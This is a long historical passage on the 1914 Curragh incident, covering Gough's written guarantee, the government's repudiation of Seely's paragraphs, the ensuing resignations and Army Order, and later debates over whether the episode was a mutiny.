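Gough reached his mother's flat in London on Sunday morning. His brother told him that the War Office now meant to call the affair a complete misunderstanding, say that nobody should have put Paget's alternatives to the officers, and send them all back to their commands. Roberts had left Gough a note to much the same effect. But Gough did not trust his superiors, and he was inclined to resign when he met Parker and MacEwen at the War Office. The three agreed not to go back if the army could put them in the same position again.

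Ewart, who was responsible for discipline, then interviewed Gough with Macready present. He asked whether an officer had any right to question when he should go in support of the civil power. Gough said, "None whatever." He added that Paget had never ordered him to go, but had given him two alternatives, and that he had accepted one.

Gough's answer was strong because he had granted the principle, and Ewart could hardly charge him with choosing an option that his own commander-in-chief had offered. He could probably have returned to the Curragh that night with his command and reputation intact. Instead he decided not to return until he had a written guarantee that neither he nor his officers would be ordered again to impose Home Rule on Ulster.

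Gough's answer to Ewart is hard to reconcile with his demand for a guarantee. Once the bill became law, the police and the courts would have to enforce it in Ulster like any other Act, and if they could not, they would call for troops. Gough could not reasonably accept that he had no right to question such a call and also ask for a promise that it would never come.

Asquith made a similar point to the Commons. He said Gough had asked on 20 March about duties he thought he was about to receive, which any officer might do. By 23 March Gough was asking about a law that Parliament had not yet passed.

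Gough denied that Ulster was his main concern. In his memoirs he wrote that he "was not really a very interested Ulsterman" but felt that politicians were using the army as a pawn. The historian Diarmaid Ferriter reports in The Irish Times that Gough also said privately that the issue had more to do with the War Office's attitude and with Paget, whom he called "a stupid man". These grievances may well explain his anger, but they do not explain why he wanted a promise about Home Rule, since a promise never to repeat Paget's ultimatum would have dealt with Paget.

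He also gave Wilson a written account of Paget's conference. Wilson called it "a perfect God-send" and promptly sent a copy to Bonar Law, telling him to use it freely.

### The interviews of 23 March

Over breakfast on Monday, Gough and Wilson agreed that any offer must be in writing and must state that Gough would not have to use his troops to coerce Ulster. Gough saw French and Ewart at a quarter past eleven. French said there had been a great misunderstanding, and told him to return to his command as if nothing had happened. Gough said he could not without a definite assurance that the army would not ask his officers again to enforce the present Home Rule Bill on Ulster.

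French immediately gave Gough that assurance orally and, by Gough's account, without consulting any minister. When Gough asked for it in writing, French asked, "Is my word not good enough?" Gough later wrote that he had no faith in French's promises but did not want to say so. After a long silence, French decided to take him to Seely. On the way he begged Gough to go back to Ireland, saying that otherwise the whole War Office would resign, and that he himself would have resigned if anyone had tried to penalise Gough.

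They found Paget with Seely. According to Gough, Seely lectured him on the army's duty to the civil power and said that the Prime Minister had just stated that the government was not planning to coerce Ulster, which ought to be enough for him. Gough asked again for a written promise, and Seely replied indignantly that no soldier would dictate to the government. In the silence that followed, French suggested that Gough could not keep his subordinates' respect unless he had a paper to show them. Gough thought this was nonsense, but he "hastened to thank" French because it gave Seely a way out. Seely then agreed to a memorandum and left Ewart to draft it. Gough was to come back for it at four.

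Seely's versions are gentler. In the statement he wrote for Lord Morley, the Lord President of the Council, to read to the Lords, he said that Gough had found it difficult to make his officers understand the position without a document, and had begged for one. French's face-saving excuse had become the official account. Seely told the Commons that Gough had merely suggested that writing might prevent further misunderstandings, and that he himself had thought it "not only desirable but necessary". He did not mention in either version that Gough had refused to go back without a document.

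A letter Gough sent to Ewart the same day supports his own account. In it he asked whether, if the Home Rule Bill became law, his officers could be made to enforce it on Ulster "under the expression of maintaining law and order".

### Three authors, one document

Ewart, perhaps with French's help, wrote a draft and sent it to the Cabinet, which discussed it while Seely was reporting to the King at Buckingham Palace. Ministers cut it down to three paragraphs. Seely returned as the meeting was breaking up, and Asquith, who had only a moment to spare, gave him the amended text. Seely added two more paragraphs with the help of Morley, who was still in the room. French and Ewart put their initials beside Seely's, and at about half past four they handed the paper to Gough, who wanted to add another sentence.

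| Part | Who wrote it | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | The Cabinet, from Ewart's draft | The Army Council was satisfied that the resignations had arisen from a misunderstanding. |
| Paragraph 2 | The Cabinet, from Ewart's draft | Soldiers must obey lawful commands to protect public property, to support the civil power in disturbances, or to protect inhabitants' lives and property. |
| Paragraph 3 | The Cabinet, from Ewart's draft | Paget's questions were meant to raise only this point, and the Council was glad to learn that Gough's officers would never disobey such orders. |
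| Paragraph 4 | Seely, with Morley | The government could still call on any of its troops, in Ireland or anywhere else, to keep order and help the civil authorities. |
| Paragraph 5 | Seely, with Morley | The government had "no intention whatever" of using its troops in this way to "crush political opposition" to what the bill proposed. |
| Note | Gough, with Wilson's help; French initialled it | Gough took the last paragraph to mean that his troops would not have to "enforce the present Home Rule Bill" in Ulster, and that he could promise his officers this. |

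Asquith told the Commons that the Cabinet's three paragraphs carefully avoided "any kind of assurance", and Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour leader, agreed that without Seely's additions the paper was "no undertaking at all". The Cabinet had indeed promised nothing about the future, but it conceded more about the past than either man acknowledged. It did not punish the officers, and it defined their duty as protecting property and keeping order, which was almost exactly what they had offered to do on Friday night. It also said that nobody had meant to ask them for anything else. The third paragraph even implied that Paget was supposed to put questions to his officers, though ministers later denied telling him to.

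The fourth paragraph stated ordinary law, and Asquith called it "quite innocuous". The fifth caused the trouble because it left unclear whether armed resistance to an Act of Parliament was political opposition or disorder. Seely told the Commons he had meant that soldiers would not have to make people submit to a law they disliked by shooting others who had shot nobody. The Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, read the two paragraphs together to mean that if anyone in Ulster attacked a single policeman, the army still had to give its full assistance. This reading made the promise a small one, because Home Rule would reach Ulster through policemen, tax collectors and magistrates, and any violence against them would bring in the troops.

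A Unionist officer could fairly read the same words as a much larger promise. He saw the Volunteers' resistance to Home Rule as the political opposition that the government had promised not to crush. Balfour, who coined the lasting name "peccant paragraphs" for the additions, predicted that the whole army would take them as its charter. When ministers withdrew them on 25 March, Lord Lansdowne asked whether the government now meant to keep open the option of crushing its opponents. Although this was a debating point, it showed how hard the promise would be to take back.

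Gough and Wilson saw the ambiguity at once. French was impatient and said the King was waiting to hear whether the matter was settled, but Gough insisted on studying the text with his brother, the two colonels and Wilson. Gough then wrote his interpretation on a sheet of War Office paper and took it back to French, with Parker and MacEwen as witnesses. French, whose hands were shaking, thought for a moment, said it seemed all right, wrote "That is how I read it" underneath and initialled it.

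French had now signed very nearly the promise that Wilson had drafted on Saturday and Seely had turned down. Gough's brigade might still have had to go north under Seely's paragraphs if the Volunteers fired on the police, but the note allowed it to stay in barracks whenever an operation was meant to enforce Home Rule, whoever had started the fighting. The note covered only the troops under Gough and his colonels, and only the present bill. But the government could hardly have excused one brigade and sent the others, especially with Haig predicting trouble at Aldershot.

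French had no authority to bind the government, so his note had little legal force. It mattered to Gough because the head of the army, who would advise ministers on any campaign in Ulster, had told him in writing that his brigade would not have to fight in one. Seely said that he learned of the note only on the morning of 25 March, and that neither French nor the War Office had kept a copy. According to a Daily Mail report reprinted in the Wairarapa Daily Times' *Inglorious Figure* (1914), the Cabinet heard of French's signature a day earlier.

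### Why Seely added to the Cabinet's text

Seely took the blame but defended his intentions. He said he had missed the discussion and did not know his colleagues regarded their text as final. It looked incomplete to him, so he filled it out to match what he had told Gough that morning. He had also received Gough's letter about enforcing the bill but "paid little attention to it", because Gough could not yet have seen the document.

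There is good evidence that Seely thought he was stating agreed policy. Morley saw nothing wrong with the paragraphs either. According to The Spectator of 4 April 1914, he admitted making one or two slight verbal changes, but said that the paragraphs did not differ "in spirit or substance" from the Cabinet's. He also thought they matched an answer he had given in the Lords, with the Cabinet's approval, on Monday 23 March. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Haldane, told the Lords the same day that the government would issue no orders for the coercion of Ulster. On 31 March Morley still said, in words quoted in Hansard for 16 April 1914, that he did "not repent" of the paragraphs as his own view of government policy.

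Asquith disclosed that Ewart's draft had contained a passage on the same subject, which in some respects went further than Seely's paragraphs, and that the Cabinet had struck it out. This makes Seely's blunder look more serious, because he was restoring, in milder words, a promise that his colleagues had just removed. If he could see the deletion on the sheet that Asquith gave him, he should have asked about it. Morley is harder to excuse, since he had stayed behind after the meeting that made the cut. Cummins is amazed that a man of Morley's principles helped to tamper with a Cabinet paper.

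It is also possible that colleagues encouraged Seely to make the promise and then used him as a scapegoat. Asquith had told him to settle the matter before Parliament met, and French and Ewart both wanted Gough to have his assurance. But if the Cabinet had wanted to make the promise, it would have had no reason to delete it. Asquith also said that he challenged Seely as soon as he saw a typed copy of the letter on Monday evening, after telling the Commons that the officers had returned unconditionally. Seely answered, "It is too late", because Gough had already taken the letter away. They spoke before the newspapers printed the terms, and Seely was sitting beside Asquith when Asquith described the conversation.

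The scapegoat theory is more convincing for what came later. The government disowned the paragraphs on Wednesday, and Grey explained that they looked like a reply to an officer who was making conditions. He did not say that they were wrong about policy. Seely took the blame for a promise that several of his colleagues thought harmless, and the most damaging part of the document was the note, which he had not seen. Even so, an honest mistake, hasty and somewhat careless, explains what he did on Monday better than a scheme does.

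### How the terms got out

At five o'clock on Monday, about half an hour after Gough received the paper, Wilson assembled the officers of his directorate and read them the statement that French had initialled. One of the officers, Archibald Wavell, who became a field marshal in the Second World War, described the meeting in a letter to his father. Most of the officers thought that the army had won a great victory, and Wilson was openly jubilant. He said that "the Army have done what the opposition failed to do" and would probably bring down the government.

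Wavell was appalled. He accepted that the army had won a political battle, but he thought that victories of that kind might destroy the country's political stability. "What right", he asked, "have the army to be on the side of the opposition", and what business had it causing a government to fall? His letter is among the best evidence for how the settlement looked inside the War Office, because he wrote it at the time, to his family, about his own chief, and gained nothing by it. It also shows that an officer could condemn the refusal without prompting from a Liberal minister.

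Wilson had meanwhile told Bonar Law everything. He expected the government to object to the fifth paragraph and French to get into trouble for approving the note, but he did not warn French.

On Tuesday morning *The Times* printed an accurate summary of the promise. Gough had agreed to keep the terms confidential, but he and French both appear to have passed them to H. A. Gwynne, the editor of the Unionist *Morning Post*. MacDonald complained that the assurances had hardly reached Gough before they were in the Conservative press. He had also heard that Gough had shown the paper to anyone who wanted to see it at a Conservative club, though he offered no proof. In a notice of M. L. Connelly's article on the press and the affair, the Institute of Historical Research stresses the newspapers' crucial role and the army's attempts to use them for political purposes.

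The guarantee became broader as it was retold. When Gough got back to Ireland, his soldiers cheered him, and he told them at the gates of his house that he had a guarantee that they would not have to bear arms against Ulstermen. The Dominion also carried his statement to the *Daily Telegraph* that "in no circumstances" would the army use his men to force Home Rule on Ulster, although the written note covered only the present bill. Gough added that if it came to civil war they would "rather fight for Ulster than against her", which is hard to reconcile with his later claim to have had little interest in Ulster. In another version, which *The Times* also printed, French had written "Yes, this is so" under Gough's question, which was firmer than what he actually wrote.

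Sir William Robertson, the Director of Military Training, tried on Tuesday to convince French that the government would never accept the note. French would not listen, and he had still not told Seely about it when *The Times* came out. Wilson told French that ministers would probably dismiss him when they learned what he had signed, but not to worry, because the army would stick by him.

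## Repudiation, resignations and consequences, 24 March to August 1914

On Tuesday 24 March, after *The Times* published the terms, the government's supporters turned against the government. *Which to Rule?*, a cable report in a New Zealand newspaper, reported that ministers were threatened with a widespread revolt in their rank and file and that Liberals, Labour members and Irish Nationalists were all condemning them. Asquith had known since Monday evening that Seely had added to the Cabinet's text, but he did not publicly disown the additions until Wednesday. The Unionist MP Leo Amery later called the repudiation an expedient to meet the "whirlwind" that one trade unionist had raised in the Commons on Tuesday.

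### Officers and strikers

John Ward, the MP for Stoke, was a former navvy who led a navvies' union. During a Commons debate on army funding, Amery moved to reduce the sum by £100, the customary way of raising a complaint, and Ward seconded the motion only so that he could reply. According to Hansard for 24 March 1914, he said that if officers could choose which laws to enforce, MPs had better first meet a committee of officers and ask what Parliament might pass.

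He then read out two articles from the *Daily Herald*, which spoke for the syndicalists, the wing of the labour movement that wanted workers to take control of industry through strikes. One told private soldiers that their officers had claimed the right to choose when to obey, and urged them to follow the example and never fire on their own class. Ward disagreed with the article, but read it to show the Unionists what their argument would justify if others used it. *In the House of Commons Further Speeches* reports that MacDonald made the same point when he said the syndicalists had inoculated the Tories with their "poisonous views".

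J. H. Thomas, a leader of the railwaymen's union, cited the syndicalist leader Tom Mann, who had gone to prison for urging soldiers not to shoot strikers. Thomas thought Mann had done nothing worse than what Carson had been doing for two years. He also cited a railwayman named Crowsley, whom the police had arrested for handing soldiers leaflets with a similar message. Crowsley had pleaded his conscience and asked the union for a lawyer and out-of-work pay, but it gave him neither. Thomas asked the Unionists, who had approved of the union's decision, how Crowsley's conscience differed from Gough's.

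Unionists answered that soldiers in a strike only protected life and property. Thomas could counter with the railway strike of August 1911, when Asquith told union leaders that he would put the civil and military forces of the Crown at the railway companies' disposal to keep food moving. Thousands of the strikers were army reservists, so the government could have called them up to run the trains they were refusing to run. A week after this exchange, a member asked whether officers with conscientious objections had been allowed to "disappear" during the 1911 strike, as officers from Ulster now could. Grey replied, "Not to my knowledge" (Hansard, 31 March 1914).

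Lord Robert Cecil, a Conservative, made the most careful defence of the officers. He distinguished riot from civil war by comparing a pirate, who robs for himself, with a privateer, who may do much the same things on behalf of an organised community. He said the looters at Tonypandy in 1910 had wanted goods from the shops, while the Ulstermen had banded together for a political idea. He argued that a soldier facing a civil war had to decide which side was right, because no infallible authority could decide for him. He asked Labour members to imagine a government that took the right to form unions away from some workers, let them organise a force of their own for two years, and then sent the army to destroy their unions. He asked whether Labour would blame the soldiers who refused.

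None of the Labour speakers who followed answered that question, though it deserved an answer. But Cecil's distinction had the strange result that soldiers had to suppress a hungry, leaderless crowd as a riot, while a movement with 100,000 drilled men and a government in waiting could appeal to their consciences. Ward had already asked whether nearly four million trade unionists could gain the same privilege simply by saving up for a military organisation. Thomas said that his union had given the railway companies notices expiring on 1 November, and that on the Unionist doctrine he ought to spend its £500,000 on rifles.

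The government was open to the same charge of favouring officers, since it had prosecuted the men who appealed to privates and was now sending Gough back to his brigade. On 30 March a member asked about the *Herald* articles, and the Home Secretary, Reginald McKenna, replied, according to Hansard, that he did not think they called for action. He gave no reason, but it would have been hard to prosecute a newspaper that week for recommending that soldiers follow their officers' example.

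### The repudiation of 25 March

On Wednesday Seely told the Commons that he had offered his resignation, and Asquith refused it. Asquith announced that the Cabinet had never approved the last two paragraphs of the document. According to Hansard, he said that no government of his would let any body of men in the Crown's service demand assurances about what they would have to do in circumstances that had not arisen. Admitting such a claim, he said, would put ministers and the House of Commons "at the mercy of the Military and Navy".

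Asquith allowed that a servant of the Crown might one day have to decide his duty by his conscience, but he objected to settling the matter beforehand by negotiation. The government can punish an officer who refuses an order and send someone else, but an officer who obtains a promise has changed the policy before Parliament has finished passing the law. MacDonald agreed, saying that the officers were unwilling to coerce Ulster but "perfectly willing to coerce this Government". In his view, they could resign or ask what an order meant, but they could not ask the government to promise that it would never use them to enforce an Act.

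Bonar Law replied that the War Office, not Gough, had raised the question. It had asked him, through Paget, whether he would fight Ulster, and after answering he could hardly return to his command without making his position plain. Lord Charles Beresford, the retired admiral, agreed that the original mistake was to ask. Bonar Law's reply is fair to Gough's letter of 20 March but is a weaker defence of what he did on 23 March, after his superiors had withdrawn the question and told him to go home as if nothing had happened.

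Balfour argued that obedience must have a limit. He compared Ward to the extreme Tories of the late seventeenth century, who taught that subjects must never resist their rulers. Ward objected that hardly anyone could vote in those days. Balfour said this made no difference. It surely made some difference, because in 1914 opponents of Home Rule could try to remove the government at an election, which the law required by the end of 1915.

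Bonar Law rested his case on the voters, repeating that if they endorsed Home Rule his party would drop all unconstitutional opposition to it. Asquith quickly pointed out that Bonar Law would accept one vote of the whole United Kingdom as moral authority for coercing Ulster, while the government was offering each Ulster county a vote on whether to stay out. The Unionists' best answer was that the offer lasted only six years. A soldier who took Bonar Law's position seriously objected only to fighting Ulstermen before an election, and had to judge for himself whether the government had a mandate. MacDonald said that believing it had no mandate was the plainest badge of party opinion.

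Bonar Law also said that if he were an officer ordered to join an expedition against Ulster, he would ask to resign. If the army refused and court-martialled him, he said, it would be his duty to be shot rather than "shoot innocent men", though he did not know whether he would have the courage. When Sir Henry Dalziel, a Liberal, asked whether this also applied to privates, he said it did.

He was much less solemn about Seely's resignation, saying he had heard of people being thrown to the wolves, but never of wolves who had promised beforehand not to eat their victim. Beresford asked whether Gough and his officers were still serving under the paper they had been given, or could now be tried for refusing an order. He said the officers could not "be in two positions at once".

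### The Army Order of 27 March

The government's answer for the army as a whole was a Special Army Order headed "Discipline". Some accounts place it later, but Asquith read it to the Commons on Friday 27 March and said that it was dated that day. Hansard for 27 March 1914 gives its three articles:

1. No superior may question an officer or soldier about what he would do if he had to obey orders that depended on "future or hypothetical contingencies".
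2. No officer or soldier may ask for assurances about the orders he may have to carry out.
3. Every officer and soldier must obey all lawful commands to safeguard public property, to support the civil power in the ordinary execution of its duty, or to protect lives and property when the peace is disturbed.

The first article prohibited what Paget had done on 20 March, and the second what Gough had done on 23 March. The third repeated almost word for word the duty described in the Cabinet's part of Gough's document, and mentioned neither Ulster nor crushing political opposition. Harold Tennant, the War Office minister, confirmed in Hansard for 15 April 1914 that a command still had to be lawful. The Unionist Rowland Hunt then asked whether the army could lawfully be used to drive Ulster out of the Union once Home Rule was in operation, the question that had troubled Gough.

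Bonar Law said he could not object to the principle of any of the articles, and that only the government's "incredible folly" had made them necessary. Another Unionist, whom the Evening Post's *In the Commons Resignations & Army Order* (1914) identifies as Captain Morrison-Bell, called the order the grossest insult to the whole army. He said officers were usually "officers and gentlemen" but would prefer to be gentlemen if they had to choose. He thought the army would have gone to Ulster if ministers had simply ordered it to, but did not reconcile this with his warning that officers would put their convictions first.

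The order was sensible as discipline. An army cannot function if officers negotiate each campaign in advance, and Paget's question had forced men to refuse who might never have needed to. But an officer with scruples now had to wait for an actual command, and if he refused it he would be committing the offence of disobedience, probably in front of his men. He could still try to resign beforehand, since no article forbade it, but under the instructions of December 1913 the army would remove him if he gave his reason. Ministers could no longer ask whether the army would enforce Home Rule, and could find out only by trying to use it in Ulster.

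### The resignations

French and Ewart attended the Army Council meeting that approved the order, although they had offered to resign the day before. Asquith told the House that they had no quarrel with the government over policy. They had initialled a document believing that it carried the Cabinet's authority, and felt they could not stay once the Cabinet had disowned it. French was in a more difficult position because he had also initialled Gough's note, which went well beyond anything Seely had written.

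The government spent the weekend trying to keep French and Ewart but failed. On Monday 30 March Asquith announced that both men were resigning, along with Seely. Seely told the Commons that he agreed with his colleagues on policy, but that it had appeared, against his intention, that the government had made a bargain with a group of officers about the terms on which they would serve (Hansard, 30 March 1914). He said he had wanted to resign from the start and could not remain after the two soldiers had given up their posts for signing the same paper. He conceded that the position "may be difficult to defend logically".

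The penalties were illogical. The war minister, the head of the army and the general responsible for discipline all lost their posts over the guarantee. Gough, who had demanded it, kept his brigade, and Paget kept his command. Morley, who had helped Seely with the two paragraphs, also offered to resign but stayed in the Cabinet.

Asquith then announced that he would take the War Office himself. The law at the time required a member who accepted such an office to give up his seat and stand for election again, so he left the House at once. Bonar Law protested that the Commons was about to debate the second reading of the Home Rule Bill without the prime minister. Irish members recalled that Gladstone, on the advice of his law officers, had taken on a second office in 1873 without leaving the House. Asquith replied that the law officers were "all of one opinion now".

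Asquith's absence was short because the Unionists did not contest the seat at East Fife. In a campaign speech summarised in The Spectator of 11 April 1914, he said that soldiers, like civilians, must comply with the lawful demands of the civil power. He accused the Tories of inventing a "dispensing and discriminating power" for the army. The phrase recalled the Stuart kings, who had claimed a right to dispense with Acts of Parliament until Parliament curbed it in 1689.

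Asquith's decision to take over the War Office reassured Liberals that no general would intimidate the minister in charge, and it calmed the House. The Spectator noticed a better temper in the debates that week, and reported that Grey had offered an early general election if the opposition would, among other things, let the Plural Voting Bill through. Balfour warned that the change of mood did not mean that members agreed. "It means that we are frightened," he said.

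### What remained of the guarantee

The government had disowned the paragraphs but never told Gough. Asquith admitted this to Amery on 16 April, saying it had not seemed necessary in view of what ministers had said in the House. That night, according to Hansard, Amery asked how an officer was supposed to learn his duty from newspaper reports of speeches, and whether the army's paymasters would raise wages because a minister had mentioned it in the Commons.

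Amery added that the speeches contradicted each other. Herbert Samuel, the Postmaster-General, had said two days earlier that if Ulster persisted, coercion would become necessary as well as legitimate. Birrell had said that Ulster must be won and that force could not do it. Seely still called his paragraphs the true Liberal view. Amery also claimed that no minister had repudiated the note that French initialled. Seely had told the House on 25 March that French had meant only to reassert the two paragraphs, which left it unclear whether the government rejected French's words or only Gough's reading of them.

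Ward replied that writing to Gough now would repeat the original blunder, because it would reopen a discussion with an officer about orders nobody had given. This argument was ingenious but weak, since the new Army Order forbade soldiers to ask for assurances but did not stop the War Office from withdrawing one. Ministers more probably kept quiet because a letter might have led Gough to resign and restarted the crisis.

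Ward understood that Gough had lodged the paper in a London bank. Newspapers had already quoted Gough as saying that the guarantee was safely in his officers' hands, that Asquith would be unwise to go back on it, and that "Seely ought to go". The Liberal member Josiah Wedgwood raised this on 26 March. According to Hansard, Seely, who was still war minister, replied that there would be an inquiry, but that he must meanwhile assume Gough had said no such thing. Hunt asked whether Gough still held French's undertaking that his brigade would not be used, and Seely would not answer.

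The Lord Chancellor's assurance changed in a similar way. On 23 March Lord Haldane told the Lords that ministers would issue no orders for the coercion of Ulster, and peers took this as a promise about the future. The official report then added the word "immediate", so that the sentence read "no orders will be issued for the immediate coercion of Ulster". Hansard for 1 April 1914 records a peer reading out the revised text and protesting that nobody had heard "immediate" in the chamber, and that it now sounded as though coercion would come later. Haldane admitted the same day that he had added the word himself, and said that newspapers had taken the sentence out of context and changed its meaning. Members could correct their speeches for the official report, but this correction turned a general assurance into a temporary one, a week after a general assurance from Seely had embarrassed ministers.

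By April the promise had no legal force, and the government had taken care to say so. In practice, the government did very little that the promise would have prevented. Macready's instructions in Belfast that month were to remain on the defensive and not to attack Carson's provisional government if he proclaimed it. Nobody tested whether Gough would have obeyed an order to go north after the repudiation.

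In July, Asquith said he was not aware of any officers or units unwilling to obey. Ward, who had asked the question, pointed out that Lord Roberts had just said the opposite in the Lords (Hansard, 13 July 1914). Asquith's answer was probably true, but it gave the House little information because his own order had, since March, forbidden anyone to find out.

### The British Covenant and the Larne rifles

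Several things that strengthened the Ulster Unionists that spring did not result from the Curragh. One was the British Covenant, a declaration for people in Great Britain modelled on the Ulster one. Milner and Amery were among its organisers, and they launched it at the beginning of March, more than two weeks before Paget's conference. Signatories held that carrying Home Rule without an election was contrary to the spirit of the constitution, and that they would be justified in taking any effective action to stop it, in particular action to prevent "the armed forces of the Crown being used" to deprive Ulstermen of their rights as citizens.

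The Liberal Thomas Lough read these words to the Commons on 24 March and said they committed the signatories to persuading soldiers to refuse. Cecil, who had signed, denied it. Lough overstated his case, since the words could equally cover the plan for the Lords to amend the Army Act. But a promise to support *any* effective action to keep the army out of Ulster did not exclude encouraging officers to refuse. The organisers claimed nearly two million signatures by the summer. The Curragh incident probably helped them by showing that the danger they described was real.

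The Larne gun-running was also under way before the crisis. The Volunteers' agent, Major Frederick Crawford, bought the rifles in Hamburg, and on the night of 24 to 25 April the Volunteers landed about 24,600 of them, with some three million rounds, at Larne and the smaller harbours of Bangor and Donaghadee. They blocked the roads, cut the telephones and carried the weapons away in hundreds of motor cars before the police or the army interfered. It was by far their largest operation yet, and it armed perhaps a quarter of the force with modern or fairly modern rifles.

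The Curragh may have had more effect on what the government did next. Asquith called the landing a grave and unprecedented outrage and promised to vindicate the law, but nobody was prosecuted and the troops did not search for the rifles. A search would have meant sending soldiers into the homes of armed Volunteers five weeks after a brigade's officers had said they would rather be dismissed than start operations against them. But Asquith had declined to prosecute the Ulster leaders long before March 1914, so the Curragh gave him another reason not to act. On 28 April, Churchill ended a fierce speech against the Unionists by inviting Carson to name the safeguards he wanted for Ulster and, in return, to help make a settlement.

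### The growth of the Irish Volunteers

Nationalists responded to these weeks by joining the Irish Volunteers in large numbers. They had founded the movement in Dublin in November 1913, in imitation of the Ulster force, and it had grown slowly through the winter. Published figures for its strength in 1914 range from 10,000 to 180,000, mostly because they refer to different dates. The police estimated about 10,000 members at the end of 1913. The total passed 100,000 in the early summer, and the figures of 150,000 to 180,000 date from the weeks around the outbreak of war. All these figures count enrolled men. Far fewer drilled regularly, and only a few thousand had rifles.

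The rise was therefore concentrated in the months after the Curragh and Larne, and it is reasonable to connect them. A Nationalist who had trusted Parliament to deliver Home Rule had now seen officers get terms from the War Office and Unionists import an arsenal unpunished. The two events came too close together to say how much of the growth each produced. Redmond was also responsible for part of it, because in June he insisted on putting his own nominees on the Volunteers' committee, after which his party's supporters joined in large numbers.

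In July Morley told the Lords that the new force proved the Irish people had not lost faith in Home Rule. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1914) was "not so sure". The doubt was reasonable, since a man might join because he believed in Home Rule or because he no longer believed that Parliament could deliver it.

On 26 July the Irish Volunteers landed about 900 rifles at Howth, near Dublin, in daylight. Unlike at Larne, the authorities called out troops to help the police seize the weapons. On their way back to barracks, soldiers of the King's Own Scottish Borderers fired on a hostile crowd at Bachelor's Walk in Dublin, killing three people and wounding more than thirty. Fergusson had earlier talked ten officers of the same regiment out of leaving. The Ulster Volunteers at Larne had the advantage of darkness and surprise, and the soldiers in Dublin fired without orders from the government,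 but Nationalists readily believed that the army treated the two sides differently.

### The exclusion of Ulster

Asquith had already offered the Ulster counties six years outside Home Rule on 9 March, so the idea of exclusion predated the Curragh. The incident weakened the government's threat to enforce Home Rule there. Until 20 March, ministers could tell Carson that the law would be enforced if he turned down a compromise. Afterwards both sides knew that some of the army might not help enforce it, and Carson had less reason to accept a time limit. He had also refused the limit before the crisis, which suggests that the Curragh hardened a deadlock that already existed.

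The Commons passed the Home Rule Bill for the third and last time in May, and the Parliament Act meant the Lords could no longer stop it. Ministers put the offer on Ulster into a separate Amending Bill, which they introduced in the Lords in June. The peers rewrote it to exclude the whole province permanently. *Lords and Home Rule*, a press cable of July, reports that Lord Crewe resisted them, saying it was not right to coerce the Ulster Catholics into something they did not want. Lord Lansdowne, for the Unionists, would not guarantee that even his amendment would prevent civil conflict.

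Crewe had taken the Unionists' favourite word and applied it to the people whom exclusion would trap. The officers' refusal had left these people out of account. Gough's officers had objected to forcing Protestants out of one state, but there was no comparable body of officers to object to keeping the Catholics of Tyrone or Fermanagh in it. In late July the King brought the party leaders together at Buckingham Palace, where they failed to agree on the area to be excluded and barely discussed how long exclusion should last. War then interrupted their negotiations. Parliament enacted Home Rule in September and suspended it at once, promising to deal with Ulster later, and in 1920 it partitioned Ireland with six counties in the north. By then the war and the Easter Rising of 1916 had changed Irish politics so much that it would be rash to trace the border to the Curragh. The evidence supports,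 at most, the claim that after March 1914 no government seriously proposed to put Protestant Ulster under Dublin by force.

### Germany and the army at war

Some people blamed the affair for encouraging Germany. James Gerard, the American ambassador in Berlin, later wrote that the Germans had taken the Ulster movement for a real revolution and expected Ireland to rise as soon as war came. German newspapers had followed the quarrel, and a reader of Wilson's forecasts would have thought the British army was about to break up.

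The claim that this helped to cause the war is much harder to support. Germany planned to defeat France in weeks, and German planners gave little weight to a British force of a few divisions, united or not. The German ambassador in London also warned Berlin repeatedly in July that Britain would probably fight. Irish troubles may have made it easier for some officials to disbelieve him, but those officials had stronger reasons for hoping that Britain would stay out, including the split in Asquith's Cabinet over a European war.

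The British army held together when war came in August, contrary to any expectation in Berlin that it would fall apart. Asquith handed the War Office to Lord Kitchener on 5 August. French, who had resigned as head of the army four months before, took command of the expeditionary force in France. Gough's brigade and Fergusson's division went with him. Hogg of the 4th Hussars, who had telegraphed Churchill that the brigade could be saved, died of wounds in early September.

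Gough rose from brigadier to army commander in two years, but lost his command after the German breakthrough of March 1918. Seely never sat in the Cabinet again, and commanded a Canadian cavalry brigade in France. Paget did not get a command there. Wilson went to France as one of French's senior staff officers. When French wanted to make him chief of staff at the end of 1914, Asquith and Kitchener refused. Asquith had not forgotten Wilson's part in the Curragh incident. By 1918, under another prime minister, Wilson was head of the army, French's old post.

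## Mutiny, strike or lawful choice: judgements since 1914

The government charged nobody over the Curragh, and the Commons voted down an inquiry, so no court has ruled on what the officers did. A panel of judges came closest in March 2014, when Trinity College Dublin and the Irish Defence Forces held a centenary conference at the camp. Two barristers, Roger Sweetman and Eoin O'Dell, argued over whether anyone had broken the law. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Major Conference Marks Centenary of Curragh Mutiny* (2014), Sir Richard Aikens of the English Court of Appeal saw a clear case for prosecuting sedition rather than mutiny. Donal O'Donnell of the Irish Supreme Court was not convinced that anyone had committed an offence. The organisers' report, Trinity College Dublin's *The Curragh Mutiny in Context*, attributes the disagreement to the army never having received direct orders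 to do what the officers said they would refuse to do.

### The word "mutiny"

Most historians reject the word "mutiny" for the Curragh incident. Robert Blake, in History Today, wrote that the affair "certainly" was not a mutiny. The Spectator (1944) criticised a book on armies in revolutions as inaccurate for using the term, and the magazine's 1964 review of Sir James Fergusson's *The Curragh Incident* called it "a gross distortion". Mallinson (1996), in *The forgotten crisis*, thought it erroneous. A. P. Ryan used it in the title of his *Mutiny at the Curragh* (1956), but Inglis's review, *The Curragh Affair* (1956), pointed out that Ryan found only "a classic confusion of orders" at the camp itself.

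Gough was the first to argue that he had never refused to obey orders. He made the argument to Ewart in 1914 and again in 1919, when he told the *Manchester Guardian*, "On the contrary, I obeyed them."

Gough has a good defence for what he did on 20 March. Dismissal was one of the two answers the commander-in-chief had asked for, so an officer who chose it was not defying him. The Army Order of 27 March, which forbade soldiers to ask for assurances, also helps Gough a little. Ministers issued it only after he had obtained one, which suggests that the rule had not been clear before.

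The usual reason for rejecting the word "mutiny" is weaker. Mulvagh says that mutiny means refusing to obey an order, and Diarmaid Ferriter applies the same test in The Irish Times. But the military law of 1914 did not require an order, because the *Manual of Military Law* counted any combination to resist lawful military authority. Sixty officers who had agreed on a common answer were certainly a combination, but they had not resisted. They said they would rather be dismissed, and a dismissed officer has no orders to disobey. They were threatening to leave, so Mulvagh goes too far when he says that they threatened to mutiny.

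Gough's defence does not cover the following Monday, when he was no longer being offered dismissal but still refused to return to his command without a written promise. French was pleading with him rather than giving orders, so a court martial for disobedience would probably have failed. Cummins concludes that Gough was technically not a mutineer, but not "an exemplary soldier" either, because a cavalry brigadier has no business manipulating government policy.

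### Conspiracy and sedition

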